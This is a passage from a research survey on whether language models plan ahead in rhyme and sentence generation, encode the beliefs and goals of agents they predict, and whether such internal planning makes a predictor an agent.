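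Nainani and colleagues examined 60 programming tasks that the model had solved and could classify 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. Some of the planning cases are doubtful. In one, the earliest feature they traced favoured a "2" that appears much later in a formula. But that feature was in the network's first layer, on the word "find" in the instructions, so it had little chance to draw on the rest of the text. Subtracting it may have changed how the model processed the instructions, and the formula may have disappeared as a side effect.

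They also tested the base version of the model, which was trained only to predict text, before any training to follow instructions. It solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of 13 planning tasks. In one failure, features for the correct "2" competed with features for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula, and suppressing the minus sign features restored the right answer. The base model therefore had some of the same machinery, and the extra training seems to have made it better at choosing between possible continuations.

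### Steering 23 open models

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler method that needs no transcoder. The researchers averaged a model's activations over lines with one end rhyme, such as words that rhyme with "sick", and did the same for another, such as words that rhyme with "pain". They multiplied the difference between the averages by 1.5 and added it at a single token of a new poem's first line, either the last word or the line break. If the steering works, the next line rhymes with "pain" when it would have rhymed with "sick".

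Steering at the last word changed the rhyme in all 23 open models tested, which had between 1 and 32 billion parameters, usually about as reliably as the model rhymed without steering. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, in both the base and instruction-tuned versions. These base models are therefore some of the best evidence that training on prediction alone can produce a representation of the coming rhyme at the line break.

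The steering changed the words before the rhyme as well. After a first line about a house of "reddish brick", Gemma 2 9B wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When Maar and colleagues steered the model towards the sound of "pain", the second half of the line became "enduring sun and rain".

They measured this preparation by deleting the first line and the last word of the second, then asking the model to complete what was left. If the model had prepared for a certain rhyme while writing the second line, the remaining words should make that rhyme more likely even without the first line. In every model, the completions had the original rhyme more often than chance. A poem's subject could explain some of this, since a poem about night might end in "light" or "bright" without any planning. But the steered lines favoured their new rhymes nearly as strongly, even though their first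 lines hadn't changed.

Steering at the last word is harder to interpret than this test because it changes the model's record of the word it has to rhyme with. A model that did no planning and used that record only at the end of the second line would also switch from "trick" to "rain".

Maar and colleagues found a similar effect when models answered questions. They steered the models at the question mark towards answers such as "heart" or "eye", and all 23 models shifted towards the matching article, "a" or "an", before writing the noun. The researchers interpreted this as backward planning. However, questions answered with "a heart" and "an eye" differ in the article as well as the noun, so the steering direction might have carried some information about the article directly.

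### Simple planning that appears with size

Hanna and Ameisen tested that possibility on five models from the Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using prompts like the one about the accountant. All five models wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, but only the 14-billion-parameter model did as well with "an". The two smallest always chose "a", and the larger of the other two did better than the smaller.

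Transcoders for these models revealed features for the planned noun, which activated features for the matching article. When Hanna and Ameisen switched off the noun features where a model had correctly written "an", the probability of "an" fell. When they strengthened the noun features fivefold where a model had failed to write "an", that probability rose sharply, including in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. These interventions had almost no effect on cases needing "a", which a model can get right by following the more common pattern.

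A representation of "accountant" might raise the probability of "an" directly rather than through other features. The researchers tested this by strengthening the noun features while holding the other features fixed. This had a much weaker effect and harmed performance about as often as it helped, so most of the original effect must have passed through other features. They also found planning in sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there is 1", where the model needs the number before it can choose the verb. Models below 14 billion parameters could calculate the answer but wrote "there are 1 dog".

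The same models planned much less in couplets. The largest rhymed correctly about 60% of the time, but its features suggested that it began the second line with little preparation. Near the end of that line, features marking the position directed the model's attention back to the end of the first line, retrieving the sound to rhyme just before it was needed. This is close to the improvisation that Nainani and colleagues described in Gemma-2-2B.

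Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models end the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To look for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen took the second lines that the model wrote with and without this steering, removed their last words, and had the model finish both while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme equally often from both, so the words that steering had changed in the middle of the line didn't make the new rhyme more likely.

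A few couplets did contain features for a specific coming word, such as a feature for "night" that was active before the phrase "in the night". When the researchers used such features to steer simple stories, the word often appeared, but few of the texts were both coherent and led up to the word with a fitting phrase. The results also depended on the strength of the steering. Larger models produced such texts more often, which is weak evidence that they can prepare the last few words of a line, if not the whole line.

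Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after exhausting simpler ways to reduce their loss. Ordinary training may also put little pressure on models to plan, as in the path-star task, because a model that fails to predict "an" is still given that word before it has to predict "accountant".

### The last word and the line break

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the information probes can read from a model with the information the model uses. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme clearly better than a probe at the first word after the break. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 points at 27 billion.

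They then patched activations from one first line into another that differed only in its last word, such as "fear" instead of "fright", and counted how often the second line rhymed with the word from the source line. A patched poem about "a sudden sense of fright" continued "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear". The table shows the results for the largest models when Ma and Rui replaced the activations at every layer.

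| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

None of the 11 smaller models showed a clear effect at the line break either. In the two large models in the bottom rows, a probe can find information that the models don't use. They rely instead on the last word of the first line throughout the second line.

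In Gemma-3-27B, patching a single layer at the last word redirected rhymes in the early layers but stopped working around layer 30, just as patching the line break began to work. Patching the best single layer at the line break redirected 63% of the rhymes (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%, wide because there were only five pairs of lines). Five attention heads carry most of the information from the last word to the line break, and patching only what they copied redirected 57% of the rhymes.

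This establishes where the model stores the rhyme information, but Ma and Rui did not test whether that information affects the words between the line break and the rhyme. A copy of the sound of "fear" at the line break restricts the ending to words such as "appear" and "near", but the model may not choose among them until it reaches the end of the line. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, the features at the line break represented particular words.

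In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce the Haiku result in four open base models, the largest with 2.6 billion parameters. The models had to write the last line of a four-line poem. At the line break, adding a feature for a particular word had a strong but very brief effect. In one set of 720 lines from Gemma 2 2B, where the added word was "around", 703 began with it. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with the original poem.

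Because a transcoder might lack the right features, Jacopin also ran a test without one. He took two poems that differed only in the last word of the third line and copied the model's state at the line break, at every layer, from one poem into the other. The rhyme matched the poem the state came from in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without copying. The difference could be chance, and the experiment was large enough to detect a rate of 1.4%. This test covered only Gemma 2 2B, because the other model he considered for it didn't rhyme often enough. The states at the line break differed slightly between the two poems, so they contained some information about the third line's last word, but that information had no detectable influence on the rhyme.

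Jacopin considers this a limit on the Haiku result and doesn't claim to have refuted it. A small model might still prepare a rhyme using the last word itself, which it can attend to at any point while writing the next line.

### Why the studies disagree

Maar and colleagues describe implicit planning as universal in models with 1 billion parameters or more. Hanna and Ameisen find reliable simple planning only at 14 billion parameters, and Jacopin finds no planning at the line break in small models. Differences in their methods explain much of the disagreement.

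| Study | Models | Intervention on couplets | Did the ending change? | Did earlier words prepare for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features at the line break | Yes, in 70% of trials | Yes |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Features at any earlier position | No, only at the last word | No |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Steering at the last word or line break | Last word: all models. Line break: clearly in two sizes of Gemma | Yes, more than chance |
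| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Rhyme features at the end of the first line | Yes, in about 40% of trials in larger models | Little |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Patching at the last word or line break | Last word: most models. Line break: only Gemma-3-27B | Not tested |
| Jacopin | Four models, 0.6B to 2.6B | Features and patching at the line break | No | No |

The position matters most, because results at the last word show only that a model retains what it has to rhyme with, which is also necessary for rhyming without planning ahead. The studies' results at the line break are largely consistent. The two projects that tested Gemma 3 27B both found a strong effect there, and little or none in Qwen and Llama models. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma 2 9B, the other model in which Maar and colleagues found a strong effect.

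The studies also differ in their standards for planning. For the choice of "a" or "an" before a noun, Maar and colleagues counted any shift in the right direction, while Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a model reliably wrote "an" when it should. They found weak planning features even in models that usually failed to do so, so the two results are compatible.

Maar and colleagues also tested backward planning in couplets differently from Hanna and Ameisen. Once a model has written "enduring sun and", the word "rain" is likely even without the first line, so a model that prepared only its last phrase would pass Maar and colleagues' test. In Gemma 2 9B, the attention heads that carry the rhyme also have most of their effect towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme during their test. This steering may have been enough to produce the rhyme from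 either version of the line, which would have hidden a small amount of preparation. Both sets of results fit a model that prepares a phrase but rarely a whole line.

Model size explains part of the remaining difference. Gemma-2-2B wrote one project's couplet without planning ahead. In another project's couplet, it did not use the line break, but Gemma 3 27B did. However, Llama-3.1-70B doesn't use the line break despite being even larger, so something else about a model's design or training must also matter.

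Transcoders and patching can also miss a plan. A transcoder reveals only plans that match its features, and Jacopin searched for features that directly promote a rhyming word, whereas Lindsey and colleagues traced features back from a word the model had written. Patching one position fails if the model has the same information somewhere else. Steering can instead make a network appear to plan when it normally doesn't, because it may push the network into a computation it wouldn't carry out on its own.

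### Plans for paragraphs and stories

Language models can stay on one subject for many pages, which suggests that they might plan more than a line ahead. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) looked for plans for the next paragraph in Llama-3.2-3B. They define planning as having decodable information about later text, a standard that Hanna and Ameisen reject as too weak.

Researchers tried to recover a model's next paragraph from its activations at a paragraph break. In one method, they transplanted the activations into a copy of the model that was given no other text, and let it write. In the other, they translated the activations into a code that a separate network can turn into text. They then scored how closely the result resembled the paragraph the model had actually written.

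| Information available | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Activations, transplanted | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 |
| Activations, translated | 0.55 |
| All the earlier text | 0.82 |

The activations at the break were about as useful as seeing the paragraph's first five tokens. The translated version was in the right general subject area or closer 76% of the time, but it matched details of moderate depth only 3% of the time.

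Pochinkov and colleagues tried to decode an outline of a whole document from the activations just after the prompt. The decoded outlines usually matched the real one's subject to some extent, but only 24% shared even minimal details with it. A prompt normally names the subject, so recovering it is weak evidence of a plan. The model might not have chosen the missing details yet, or the method might have been unable to read them.

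They also tested when information about the next paragraph appears, using Gemma-2-9B and 20 pairs of topics. Text generated from activations just before the paragraph break had an average similarity of 0.12 to the second paragraph, compared with 0.48 at the break and 0.65 just after it. They described the model as "relatively myopic" because it mostly represented the paragraph it was about to write or was already writing.

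Dong and colleagues (2025) probed models about to write a story and found information about the coming text in the models' representations of the prompt. They interpreted this as planning. Hanna and Ameisen dispute that interpretation and report evidence against it.

Specific words are much harder to find in advance than subjects. As a check on their rhyme experiments, Ma and Rui trained probes on ordinary text. The probes became less accurate the further ahead they predicted, and at eight tokens they did no better than a method that used only word frequency. A probe did far better on the second word of a rhyming pair, which was also about eight tokens from the line break, because the rhyme narrows down the ending before the line begins.

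Causal evidence for longer plans is scarce. Maar and colleagues point to experiments in which prompts nudged models towards a wrong answer, and the models then wrote reasoning that led to it. The answer must have influenced the reasoning before the models stated it. But the prompts had already pointed to that answer, so the models didn't have to work it out for themselves.

### From a model's own words to another agent's plan

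In all the couplet experiments, the model wrote the second line itself, whereas in training it predicts lines somebody else wrote. This difference may not matter much, because the model uses the same probabilities for writing and predicting. If a representation of "rabbit" makes Claude 3.5 Haiku more likely to write "like", it also raises the probability the model gives "like" when predicting a poet's line. That would reduce its loss if the poet had also chosen "rabbit" first and written the line to end with it.

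A direct test would use couplets by human poets. Researchers could suppress the features for the planned word at the line break and measure whether the model became worse at predicting the poet's next few words. They could also test cases where the poet's line ends in "habit" but the model had represented "rabbit". A good predictor should revise its forecast as the poet's words arrive, but the planning experiments mostly let the model continue its own text.

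A rhyme is also an unusually easy goal to predict, because the poet achieves it in the text itself, the first line shows which sound is needed, and the plan covers only a few words. Someone crossing a city to catch a train has a goal outside the text. To predict her route by planning, a model would have to represent where the streets lead and which bridge is closed, then work out the detour before the text mentions it.

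None of these studies tests whether a language model does anything like that when it predicts an agent pursuing a goal in the world. Jacopin tried tasks that required finding a path across a grid, but his small models couldn't solve them, so there was no successful planning to look for inside the models.

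## Whether language models encode the goals and beliefs of those they predict

A predictor can encode an agent's goal without planning how to achieve it, and mathematics gives a reason to expect good predictors to hold information about goals. Suppose a person's behaviour depends on a goal that the text never states. As in inverse planning, the best forecast of her next word or action then depends on how probable each goal is, given her history of words and actions. An optimal predictor must therefore be in different internal states after any two histories that call for different forecasts, because the same state would produce the same forecast after both, and at least one would be wrong.

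This claim is about information, and it can be true of a very simple predictor. The walker may be heading for A, on her right, or B, on her left. To predict her steps optimally, a predictor needs only $n$, the number of steps she has taken right minus the number she has taken left. The odds that she wants A are $e^{2n}$ to 1, and a table can convert $n$ directly into a forecast. A probe could read her more likely goal from $n$, although the predictor has no separate variable for goals and never searches for a route.

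The argument doesn't apply when two goals always produce the same behaviour. If one chess player wants prize money, another wants a higher rating, and both always play to win, an optimal predictor can treat them alike. A nearly optimal predictor can also ignore a goal that rarely changes the next word, because doing so adds little to its loss.

### Belief states in transformers

Shai, Marzen and colleagues tested the idea on data for which they could calculate the optimal state exactly (*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, 2024). The data came from *hidden Markov processes*, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token with each move. One example repeats the pattern 0, 1, R, where R is a 0 or a 1 chosen at random. An observer who starts partway through doesn't know her place in the pattern. Her *belief state* is the probability she should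 assign to each place, given the tokens she has seen.

Two belief states can imply the same forecast for the next token but different forecasts for later ones. After the tokens 0, 1, the observer knows that the next token is random and that a 0 will follow it. After 1, 0, she can't tell whether the 0 was random or began the pattern. The next token is again equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after it has only a 25% chance of being 0. If she treated the two sequences alike, she would predict the next token just as well but the following one badly. Training on next tokens can therefore favour a network that keeps information that helps predict later tokens.

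A network that carries forward only its current state has to keep this information. A transformer can access earlier tokens and might recompute the information when needed, so Shai and colleagues treated their prediction about transformers as a hypothesis.

Researchers trained small transformers on two processes and used linear probes to look for the belief states. In one process, the possible belief states form a fractal pattern inside a triangle. The same pattern appeared on a plane within the network's 64-dimensional activation space. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and the probe couldn't recover it after the researchers shuffled the labels. In the other process, many belief states imply the same next-token forecast. Distances between the belief states explained 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations, compared with 31% for distances between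 next-token forecasts.

This evidence comes only from probes. Rick Goldstein also built a transformer by hand that predicts the second process perfectly without the linear layout, so the layout isn't necessary for optimal prediction. However, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that researchers have found the geometry in recurrent networks as well as transformers.

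Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for belief states in six ordinary language models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model 20,000 tokens from one of 40 hidden Markov processes. They had designed 30 of these processes, so the models had probably never seen those 30. For each combination of model and process, the best linear probe explained 83% to 99% of the variation in the belief state.

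Balcells and colleagues also changed the encoded belief state at the last ten positions to one from a different sequence, and the model's forecast shifted to match. Inserting random belief states didn't produce that shift. But a belief state includes the next-token forecast, and that part alone might have caused the effect. The researchers had also chosen processes that the models predict nearly optimally, so the results may not hold for other processes. Even on these processes, accurate prediction doesn't by itself show that a model tracks belief states, because Qwen3.5-9B was typically about as accurate as a predictor that uses only the last three to five tokens.

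The hidden states in these experiments are positions in a random process, not anyone's goals. Studies of chess games, stories and messages examine states closer to what a predictor of people would need to encode.

### Player skill in a model of chess games

A chess player's skill affects which moves an accurate predictor should expect, but a predictor given only the moves has to infer that skill. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained transformers on the text of 16 million online games, one character at a time, without giving them the rules or the players' ratings. A probe on the larger network classified White as rated below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network.

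Karvonen then averaged the network's activations over games by strong players, subtracted the average for weak players, and added or subtracted the difference while the network played against the weakest level of Stockfish. The table shows the larger network's win rate, with a draw counting as half a win.

| Start of the game | No steering | Towards high skill | Towards low skill |
|---|---|---|---|
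| Standard position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The bottom row is more informative. A position reached by random moves looks like the work of terrible players, and the probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. The network apparently went on to predict terrible moves, although steering showed that it could play much better. A system trying to win would have no reason to play worse than it could.

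The intervention is good evidence that the network's estimate of skill affects its predictions. But the direction might encode something that merely correlates with skill, such as how orderly a position looks. Skill also isn't a goal, since weak and strong players are usually both trying to win.

### Characters' beliefs

To predict what a mistaken person will do, a model has to keep that person's beliefs separate from the facts. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) uses stories such as one about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A co-worker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers paired each version of this story with a statement about what the pitcher contains. They then trained probes on Mistral-7B's attention heads to detect whether the statement was true in the story and whether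 Noor would think it was true.

Many heads carried information about what was true in the story, but only a small group in the middle layers represented the character's view well, with accuracy above 80%. Zhu and colleagues then steered two models towards the combination "true for the character, false in the story". The table gives the percentage of questions about characters' beliefs that each model answered correctly before and after steering. The last column counts only stories where the model answered both versions correctly.

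| Model | Character saw the change | Character didn't see it | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95% → 85% | 33% → 66% | 31% → 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73% → 63% | 47% → 74% | 37% → 38% |

The intervention improved Mistral's performance. In DeepSeek, it mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other, as if it had only made the model more likely to answer that the character was mistaken.

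Predicting what a character would do was harder than identifying what the character believed. Steering raised Mistral's accuracy at predicting the actions of mistaken characters from 30% to only 41%. Without steering, GPT-4 identified 98% of the false beliefs but predicted 81% of the resulting actions, while Claude 2 identified 75% of the beliefs and predicted 36% of the actions. These are old models, but the gap shows that a model can correctly identify a character's belief without using it to predict the character's behaviour.

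The mechanism that connects a character to a belief is clearest in Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, who worked mainly with Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In one of their simple stories, Bob fills an opaque container with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee. If a question asks what Carla believes is in her container, the model finds the answer in three steps:

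1. While processing the story, it labels each character, container and drink as first or second, and stores the character's and container's labels together with the drink's.
2. At the question, it uses the labels for Carla and her container to look up the matching drink's label, which is "second".
3. It uses that label to retrieve the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues tested these steps by copying activations from a run on another story, in which Carla acts first and her drink is tea. Copying the final token's activations from the last layers changed the answer to "tea", as expected if they held the answer itself. Copying them from somewhat earlier layers changed it to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. Those activations must have carried the label "first", which in the original story leads to Bob's drink. When a story states that one character can see another, the model does a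 further lookup to include what the other character did in the observer's belief.

This evidence from interventions is detailed, but it covers only two-character stories that the model answered correctly. The model also looks up a character's belief only when a question requires it, which a transformer can do because the whole story remains available. A probe could therefore fail to find a belief earlier in the text even if the model later predicts the character correctly.

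Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, tested language models on sentences in which Anna believes a cup is blue but it is really red. They found one set of directions in the activations that holds a colour and another that selects whether the answer follows Anna's belief or reality. Replacing the first set with values from another run changed answers about reality almost as strongly as answers about belief. Replacing the second set switched the answer between blue and red without bringing in a colour from the other run. The representation of "blue" therefore has no label marking it as Anna's belief. The results held in three model families at 7 billion parameters, but the task only required naming a colour, not predicting what Anna would do.

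### What the sender of a message wants

Researchers have studied encoded beliefs more than encoded goals. The most direct recent study of goals is Kwon's preprint *They Infer What You Meant* (2026), which is about people who share something they have made. Some want appreciation and others want criticism. Both kinds of message end with the same words ("the birdhouse. It works now"), and only the preceding sentence shows what the sender wants.

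A probe on Qwen2.5-3B identified the sender's wish every time when tested on phrasings it had not been trained on, while a classifier that used only the words did no better than chance. The probe was 99% accurate on versions of two models trained only to predict text. In a harder test, the sender never stated the wish but mentioned that the object was, for example, a birthday present or part of a portfolio. Probes on six models were 87% to 95% accurate in this test, compared with 65% using the words alone.

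Qwen2.5-3B nevertheless gave unwanted feedback to about a third of the senders who wanted appreciation. The probe had correctly classified what these senders wanted, so it was not simply detecting the kind of reply the model was about to write. Steering raised the share of suitable replies from 65% to 98%. Two of the other five models showed a similar gap, and the remaining three mostly gave suitable replies without steering.

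The intervention is weaker evidence than the probe. Kwon had to search for a direction and a layer that worked, and steering along the difference between the average activations failed. At full strength, the successful steering could override a sender's explicit request, so it may push the model towards praise whatever the sender wants. The wish is also a very simple goal, because it concerns only the reply and a model can act on it without working out a sequence of steps.

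Steering also affects traits of the character a model presents. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites honesty and sycophancy as examples from earlier work. These traits influence what a speaker does, but they don't specify an outcome the speaker is trying to bring about.

### Failures under small changes of wording

Models can also give correct answers about beliefs for the wrong reasons. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Michal Kosinski gave GPT-4 forty newly written false-belief tasks, and it solved about as many as six-year-old children do. In a standard version, someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and wrongly expects chocolate. Tomer Ullman changed the task by making the bag transparent. GPT-3.5 often passed the original task but then attributed the same false belief to someone who could see the popcorn. It may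 have recognized a familiar puzzle and given the usual answer. It may also have failed to infer that a person can see through a transparent bag, which would be more a gap in its knowledge of physical objects than in its understanding of beliefs.

Steele and colleagues designed their tests to expose such shortcuts. In one, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. Qwen2.5-3B named the colour Carol should expect 87% of the time, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on whether the painter she saw acted first or last, because it was partly repeating the most recent colour. The three models with 7 billion parameters succeeded in either order, and Steele and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors.

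*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) found that newer models, trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, were consistently more robust to changes of wording. The paper attributes this to the models finding the right solution more reliably, not to a new way of reasoning about minds. Because these models can write out the inference, their success provides little evidence about what their activations encode when they predict someone in a single pass.

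Simple false-belief stories no longer challenge the best models, so *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) uses harder tests. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that frontier models, which match people on many tests of reasoning about minds, can still fail when the format changes slightly. They also sometimes state correctly what another agent thinks but then don't act on it.

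### Whose goal a feature describes

Suppose researchers find a feature for revenge that is active while a language model continues a novel. The feature may represent the villain's desire for revenge, or that of the author the model infers from the style. It may also be a goal of the model itself. In all three cases, strengthening the feature could make the next sentence more vengeful, so researchers couldn't use that result to determine whose goal it is.

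The same ambiguity affects the study of Noor and the milk. Zhu and colleagues trained a probe on labels that recorded only what was true in the story, but they interpreted it as reading the model's own belief. A better test would use a story in which the capital of France is Marseille and a character thinks it is Lyon. A representation of the character's belief should then correspond to Lyon, a representation of the story's facts to Marseille, and a representation of what the model would answer outside the story to Paris.

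A feature may also represent a concept without tying it to a particular character. Steele and colleagues' colour representation was used for both belief and reality. A model might likewise use one representation of revenge for any character, with a separate mechanism linking it to a specific one. Steering that representation could make an assistant's replies vengeful even if the assistant had no goal of revenge beforehand.

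To find out whose goal a feature encodes, researchers could use texts in which the agents want different things and change one agent's goal at a time. In a chess game between a strong White and a weak Black, they could add Karvonen's skill direction to the model's activations and check whose predicted moves improve. Only White's moves should improve if the direction encodes White's skill, but both players' moves should improve if it encodes the game's overall quality.

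A similar test for text could use a story, written by an assistant at a user's request, in which a thief wants to hide a necklace and the narrator wants to expose him. The researchers would change only the thief's goal, from hiding the necklace to returning it, and patch the feature's new activations into the original run. If the feature encodes the thief's goal, his predicted actions should change while the narrator keeps dropping hints about him. A feature that encodes the narrator's goal should respond when the researchers change what the narrator wants, and it should affect the hints even in scenes without the thief.

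If the model itself has a goal, that goal should still affect its outputs after the story ends, including in tasks where no character shares it. To test this, researchers would need to remove the feature that represents the goal as well as strengthen it, because strengthening it can produce behaviour the model would not otherwise show. If removing the feature changes only what the thief in the story does, the model was probably using it to predict him.

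## Whether internal planning makes a predictor an agent

A detective who expects a burglary at a jeweller's shop studies the alarm, the guard's rounds and the back window to work out where the thief will break in. She concludes that the best plan is to climb through the window at two in the morning, when the guard is at the front. Making this plan doesn't make her a thief, even if it matches the thief's own plan in every detail, because she uses it to decide where to wait for him.

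A detective who works out a thief's plan in order to catch him doesn't want the jewels, and she doesn't use the plan to get them. Similarly, a network that computes White's mating line to predict White's move seems neither to have checkmate as a goal nor to use the line to achieve it. But the detective is still an agent, because she plans the theft to help her catch the thief. Her case shows that a system can plan for a goal it doesn't pursue, but not that it can plan without pursuing any goal. A predictor that plans might therefore be an agent with some goal of its own, even if it never adopts the goals of the people it predicts.

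Under the definition used so far, an agent selects its actions for their expected effect on a goal. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several other definitions, and whether a predictor counts as an agent depends on which of these is used.

### Planning as role play

Janus holds that the characters in generated text pursue goals and the network does not. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) developed this view for chatbots built on base models. According to the paper, such a chatbot acts, but not for itself. A character it plays can appear to have beliefs and goals, but the underlying simulator, meaning the model together with the sampling procedure, has none, "not even simulated versions".

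Shanahan and colleagues argue that a language model playing a role maintains a distribution over all the characters who would fit the conversation so far. They support this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks questions about it, and finally asks what it was. If the user then regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits all its earlier answers equally well, because it had never settled on one. On this account, a villain's desire for revenge is one of several motives that fit the story, and the model would drop it if the next paragraph ruled it out.

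The game shows a lack of commitment only where the chatbot could answer without committing to an object. Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes had features for a particular rhyming word active before it wrote the line, so models can settle at least partly on what to write in advance. Shanahan and colleagues also note that a chatbot could record its chosen object in a hidden monologue, as models that reason before answering now can. Some systems therefore commit to plans more firmly than others. But even a firm plan may belong to the character rather than to the model. The role-play view fails only if the model steers towards some outcome whichever character it plays.

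Shanahan and colleagues conceded that when a chatbot can send email or influence its user, the difference between role-playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot". Harmful actions hurt people just as much when the chatbot is only playing a role.

### The description that predicts best

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the best test of agency was whether treating a system as an agent helps to predict it. Someone playing against a chess computer could try to predict its next move from its circuits or its program, but it is much easier to assume the computer wants to win and will find a good move. Dennett called this the *intentional stance*. If the stance predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, in his view the system really has beliefs and desires, and there is no deeper fact to discover. This standard applies to people, animals and machines alike, and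 it doesn't depend on whether a chess network searches or relies on learned patterns.

We can test whether a predictor is an agent by comparing how well different descriptions of it forecast its behavior. For example, if Karvonen's chess network wanted to win, it should play strongly after 20 random moves. It plays weakly instead, as expected if it is predicting the moves of whoever played the random ones. The same test works on a language model whose prompt contains a long series of poor answers. A system that wants to answer well has no reason to give another poor answer, but a predictor does, because the earlier answers are evidence that the writer is careless.

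The test is less decisive for Leela's network. The assumption that it wants to win correctly predicts most of its top-ranked moves, because the network predicts the choices of a search designed to find winning moves.

Dennett's standard arguably does not make every good predictor an agent. A critic might say that it does, since "it wants to predict accurately" describes a good predictor's outputs very well. But we can forecast those outputs equally well without mentioning a goal, by assuming that the predictor outputs roughly the frequencies found in its training data.

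*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects to a formal version of the intentional stance that counts a system as an agent if an objective gives a compressed description of its behaviour. The objection is that this definition depends only on what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly, but it isn't trying to.

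### Whether the system would act differently if its actions had other effects

Kenton and colleagues propose that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock in a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

They illustrate the idea with a mouse on ice between two squares. The mouse ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its probability of getting the cheese is

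$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70,$$

compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. If the cheese is usually on the left instead, these figures swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will go left. It will also go left if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually slides the wrong way. To find out what the mouse wants for its own sake, experimenters can make its position irrelevant to getting the cheese. If it then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to reach the cheese.

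The definition distinguishes the detective from the thief because her actions respond to how they affect the arrest, while his respond to how they affect his profit. If the jeweller bars the back window, both revise the plan for the burglary. But if the thief learns that he can't sell anything he steals, he stays at home, and the detective has no burglar to catch. If the detective learns that waiting by the window would scare him off, she waits somewhere else.

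For a chess predictor, the equivalent test must change the effects of the network's own outputs, for example by having someone play its top-ranked moves for White. Blocking the rook's path to h4 is not such a test, because it changes White's options and so should change the forecast even if the network only predicts.

Under this definition, Kenton and colleagues don't count an existing thermostat as an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the heater began to cool the room. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room. Similarly, they consider the reinforcement learning process an agent, but generally not the trained network by itself when its weights are fixed.

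In *actor-critic* learning, one network (the critic) predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another (the actor) chooses the action with the highest prediction. Kenton and colleagues classify the critic as an agent whose goal is to predict accurately. By the same reasoning, a language model taken together with its training would be an agent with that goal, because training would have produced different outputs if the loss had scored them differently. This does not imply that the model has the goals of its characters.

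What counts as an agent also depends on how finely an observer describes the system. The actor and the critic are two agents with different goals in a detailed description, but form a single agent that tries to obtain reward in a coarser one. Kenton and colleagues accept this and say that what counts as a decision or a goal is relative to the variables in the model.

Language models complicate the claim about fixed weights. If a prompt explains that two buttons on a machine have swapped functions, a model with fixed weights may choose the other button. That looks like adaptation, but a model that was only continuing a story about a sensible operator would write the same thing. To tell these apart, experimenters would have to change what the model's own output does without changing the operator's situation. This becomes impossible once a machine carries out whatever the operator in the text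 decides, because the model's output and the operator's decision then have the same effects.

### Goals that come from learning

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that whether a system is an agent depends on how it learned. In supervised learning, which includes training to predict the next token, a system learns to give a better output for each input separately. In reinforcement learning, a system's outputs change the inputs it receives later, and it learns to exploit this. Butlin argues that only reinforcement learning gives a system goals.

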